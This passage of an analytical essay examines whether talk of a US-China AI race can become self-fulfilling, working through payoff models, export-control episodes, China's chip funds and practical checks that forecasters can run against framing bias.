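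Whether a false belief can start a race depends on the payoffs. Take a trust dilemma in which a government gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when

4 − 4*p* > 3 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/3

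A government should hold back if it puts the probability that its rival will race at 30%, but should race if it puts it at 40%. Exaggerated testimony that raised its estimate from 30% to 40% could therefore start a race, which the rival would then have good reason to join. In a prisoner's dilemma, the government would race whatever it believed about the rival, so anyone who calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy is assuming something closer to a trust dilemma.

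The prophecy can fulfil itself only if talk also changes what officials believe, those beliefs change policy, and the policy changes what the rival does. There is little evidence that talk changes beliefs. Zhang and Dafoe found no clear effect from a nationalist article, but they tested one short article on members of the public, and officials may hear the same message for years.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, examines how the belief changes policy. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This idea makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, safety rules greatly slow developers, and going faster without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that rivals catch up within months, clear rules can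 reduce uncertainty for investors, and unregulated AI gives more people access to tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The short American lead in released models supports the first objection. The second is weaker, because much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation is about environmental rules, and months of safety testing would clearly delay an AI release. The argument works even if China really is racing, since a country could still lose more than it gains by giving up oversight.

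Arguments about an AI race with China have had mixed success in American politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Lawfare quotes advertisements for the ban that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A year earlier, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety-testing bill would help China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but mainly on the grounds that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, and he signed a milder law in 2025.

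People sometimes cite the race to justify a decision that has already been made. David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. But Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1, and had promised to do so during his campaign, so the Chinese model can't have been the reason.

### Export controls as a test

Jervis also described two models of how a rival responds to pressure. The spiral model assumes a security dilemma, in which pressure makes the rival build up its strength and reassurance calms it. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand, so firmness restrains it and concessions encourage it to take more. American export controls offer a chance to compare the two models.

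| American action | Spiral model | Deterrence model | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools, October 2022 | Retaliation and more self-reliance | Restraint or concessions | It limited exports of two metals used in chips in 2023 and set up a larger state chip fund in 2024. |
| Renewed sales of some Nvidia chips, 2025 | A gradual relaxation | Purchases of as many chips as possible | It questioned Nvidia about security and limited purchases. |
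| Extension of the export blacklist to subsidiaries, September 2025 | Retaliation | Restraint or concessions | It announced sweeping controls on rare earths ten days later. Both sides suspended their measures in November. |

The first and third cases look like a spiral. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as snowballing, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But the third case also fits the deterrence model from Beijing's perspective, since Washington suspended its new rule after China threatened something painful.

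The second case doesn't fit either model well. Chinese officials did not relax when Washington allowed the sales, nor did they buy all they could. They may have concluded that a government that had cut off the supply once could do so again. In that case a spiral would be hard to reverse, because the fear of controls would remain after they were lifted. In August 2025, just after Beijing had summoned Nvidia, a University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) predicted bans on foreign chips in government procurement and a harder push for self-sufficiency. By November, Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Because the prediction was made beforehand and proved correct, it supports the spiral model better than an explanation produced afterwards would.

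It is harder to tell how much of this China would have done anyway. Beijing set up national chip funds of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second was 47% larger than the first. Another 47% increase would have made the third about 300 billion yuan, so the actual fund was about 15% above that. Three funds are weak evidence of a trend, and the second followed American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, so the trend may already include a response to American pressure. Still, China was clearly trying to build its own chip industry well before October 2022.

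The controls make racing harder for China by keeping its developers short of chips, however they affect its wish to race. They may also have led those developers to manage with less. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the chip restrictions at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have held it back, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how companies learned to do more with weaker chips as their costs rose.

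The controls probably strengthened and accelerated China's policy of self-reliance in chips. There is much less evidence that they pushed Beijing towards a sprint to AGI. The Politburo first mentioned AGI six months after the controls began, but ChatGPT came out in between and is a better explanation.

An estimator can allow for feedback by giving two probabilities for a Chinese sprint, one if the United States sprints and one if it doesn't. If these were 50% and 20%, an American sprint would raise the probability by 30 percentage points. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes the related point that an American bid for dominance may stop looking like a good bet once one considers how others would react. People who say that China would race anyway are claiming that the two probabilities are equal. The export-control case is evidence against that claim, but it can't be used to estimate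 the difference between the probabilities, because restricting a rival's chips is different from starting a sprint.

### The cost of saying nothing

If the rival is real, it would be a mistake to stop telling the race story, though its critics sometimes write as if that were the safest course. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for almost two decades while few Americans suspected its scale. AI companies that don't discuss Chinese distillation or espionage will struggle to defend themselves against either, and negotiators can't design inspections for a programme nobody will describe.

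A false alarm can also persist when no one corrects it publicly. President Eisenhower kept the U-2 photographs of the Soviet Union secret, so he couldn't use them to answer critics who said he had let the country fall behind. Something similar may be happening with AI, since three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think the United States is. A public statement would inform people about China without exaggerating its position if it said that China has capable developers, that their best released models are several months behind, and that there is little evidence of a state-directed sprint.

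### Checks to run on an estimate

The simplest check is to swap the countries' names. In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked Americans about a proposal for cutting nuclear weapons. When told it came from Reagan, 90% reacted favourably, compared with 80% when told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% when told it came from Gorbachev.

The method also works on news articles. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says that Chinese developers closed the gap with American ones "at the behest of" the Communist Party and with its substantial help. With the countries swapped, the sentence would read that American developers pulled ahead at the behest of the US government. Most American readers would accept that their government had helped but would ask for evidence that it had given the orders, and they should ask the same about the Chinese government.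 Some differences will remain after the swap because they rest on facts, such as China's restrictions on foreign travel by some AI researchers, and the estimate should keep only those.

A second check is to restate the argument without the word "race". "The United States can't pause because it would lose the race" might become "If American companies paused for six months, Chinese developers would roughly catch up with their best released models, and then…" The writer then has to say what would happen next. "China would sell more software in Southeast Asia" and "China could disarm the American nuclear deterrent" need very different evidence.

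It also helps to list who gains from each claim, including the claim that there is no race. The list should record what policy the speaker wants, whether outsiders can check the claim, and whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. When five companies that want the same subsidy make the same claim, they should count as roughly one source.

Estimators should write down their probability before and after reading a new article or briefing, and list any new facts they learned. If their estimate changed but they learned no new facts, the framing probably changed it. An organisation with enough forecasters could test the effect of framing properly by giving everyone the same facts and randomly choosing who reads a version that calls the situation a race. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it would need about 250 people per version for an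 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. A team of ten is too small for this test, but it can at least use its written record to see which paragraph changed people's minds.
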